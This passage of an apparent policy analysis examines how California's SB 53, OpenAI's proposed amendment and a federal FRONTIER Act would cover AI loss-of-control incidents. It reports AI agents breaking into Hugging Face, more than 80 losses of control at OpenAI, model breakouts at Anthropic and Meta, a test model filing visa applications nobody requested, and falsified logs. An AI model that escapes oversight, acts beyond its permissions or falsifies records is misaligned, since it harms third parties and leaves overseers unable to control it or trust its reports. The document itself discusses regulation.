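Some critics of preemption also think SB 53 is a poor model for a national law. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that later criticized the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". The group said SB 53 has no systematic way to check that companies keep their commitments and no minimum standard for what they must contain. It also said the law is hard to update, which would be a bigger problem at the federal level because Congress can take years to amend a law even when members broadly agree. Finally, it objected that SB 53 gives the government no emergency powers, so a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in its own product does not have to reduce it.

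The critique did not fault the definition of a critical safety incident. The attack on Hugging Face came eight months later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that the attack fell outside the disclosure rules in force. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The public learned about the attack from the companies.

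According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have enacted his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It might have covered the attack, though OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company did not raise the risk of harm on the scale the bill described.

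The gap affects the equivalence clause too. OES must compare a federal standard with California's own duty, so a federal rule that copied SB 53's definition would pass the test and would also miss another attack like the one on Hugging Face. OES could refuse to designate the rule, but not on the ground that it fell short of state law. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI, quoted by Government Technology, had recommended leaving room for federal action offering "a comparable degree of protection", but a comparable federal rule can have the same gaps as state law.

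The same narrow definition would do more damage if Congress enacted it as a ceiling, because only Congress could then fix it. If OES designated a federal standard with that definition, the Legislature could still widen the state duty and so force OES to reconsider. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed letting a federal agency adjust which incidents developers must report. An agency with that power could have added loss of control soon after July, although CISA's record with CIRCIA shows that agencies can be slow too.

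### How the companies' positions moved

Anthropic supported SB 53. When Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark praised it but said federal standards were still important to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Fortune (2025).

Fortune wrote that OpenAI did not endorse the bill, while Constantin says OpenAI fought it. In an August 2025 letter, Lehane asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments instead of California's own requirements, which is closer to Constantin's account.

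On 21 August 2026, about a month after the attack, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quoted the company's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development.

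OpenAI's detailed proposal was more cautious. It would limit the new incidents to behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The table applies that wording to three kinds of incident in which nobody is hurt and the model does not deceive its developer. The second is hypothetical, and the third is the Anthropic test in which a model filed real visa applications.

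| Incident | SB 53 today | SB 53 with OpenAI's wording | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Almost certainly | Probably |
| An agent escapes its test environment but reaches no outside company | No | Unclear, depends on what the agent "could" have done | Probably |
| A model files 20 visa applications that nobody asked for | No | Probably not | Unclear, because the bill does not define loss of control |

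OpenAI's wording would cover the attack that embarrassed it but might not cover escapes that stayed inside the company. The number of incidents OpenAI would have had to report, out of the more than 80 losses of control described in Bonta's complaint, may depend on the word "could". A regulator looking for early warnings would also want reports of near misses, since another failure might spread beyond the company's own network.

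### California's November recommendations

On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them in consultation with OES and a panel of four outside experts. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the recommendations would require developers to report more kinds of incident and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

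Other proposals go beyond reporting. Licensed independent organizations would test models, and state officials might assign them to companies so that developers could not choose their own auditors. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, and authority for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The shutdown order would take effect immediately, before a judge reviewed it, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). Together, the announced proposals would address three of the four complaints that Americans for Responsible Innovation made about SB 53, but not the complaint that the law is hard to update.

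The recommendations bind no one until the Legislature acts on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also asked Congress and Trump to adopt the state's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum standard.

If California had a 48-hour deadline, Alder would have to report its falsified logs to OES before it had to report them to New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours. California would also have a better claim to survive a federal floor, since its deadline would be shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. But OES would find it harder to designate the federal duty as equivalent. The federal 72-hour deadline would pass easily now because it is stricter than California's 15 days. Under a 48-hour rule, OES would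 have to decide whether a federal deadline one day longer was still "substantially equivalent".

The shutdown power raises a more serious problem, because state officials can't halt a model they don't know is dangerous, and the present clause lets a developer using a designated federal standard report only to a federal office. The announced proposals include state safety standards that refer to national and international ones, but no change to the equivalence clause. If the Legislature adopts the shutdown power, it has a strong reason to add New York's rule that developers send the state a copy of the report.

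### Disagreements that evidence could settle

The burden of duplicate reports is the easiest to check. From January 2027 developers will owe reports to three states, and they could record how long the second and third filings take. If each takes an hour, the burden argument for a single channel largely disappears, but if each takes a week of legal review, the argument is much stronger than the figures above suggest. CCIA could collect these numbers from its members, and they would be more useful to Congress than the $600 billion estimate.

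Whether states do anything useful with the reports is also a question of fact. OES could log each report that led it to warn a utility, alert another agency or question a developer, and publish the totals in its annual summary without naming companies. If several years of reports led to no action, the argument for a local response would look weak. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's experience to provide real-world evidence for federal policy. Some contributors to their guide have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or OES, so someone with less at stake should check the results.

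Testing the claim about candor would take more cooperation. Under the October practices, companies can voluntarily report control incidents to three federal agencies, and they must report some of the same incidents to states that can fine them. A reviewer with access to both reports of an incident could compare them. If the voluntary reports regularly gave more detail about causes, Congress would have a reason to keep at least one channel free of penalties.

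Independent reviewers could measure the coverage gap now if they had OpenAI's records of the 80 or more times it lost control of its agents, and similar records from Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed their own breakouts days after the attack. They could sort those events under SB 53, OpenAI's proposed wording and the FRONTIER Act, and count how many each definition misses. They might find that a broad definition would produce hundreds of trivial reports, which would support OpenAI's caution.

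Evidence will not settle whether a governor should have to rely on a federal agency to learn of a danger in the state. The answer depends on how much each side trusts the other's officials, and it may change with the administration.
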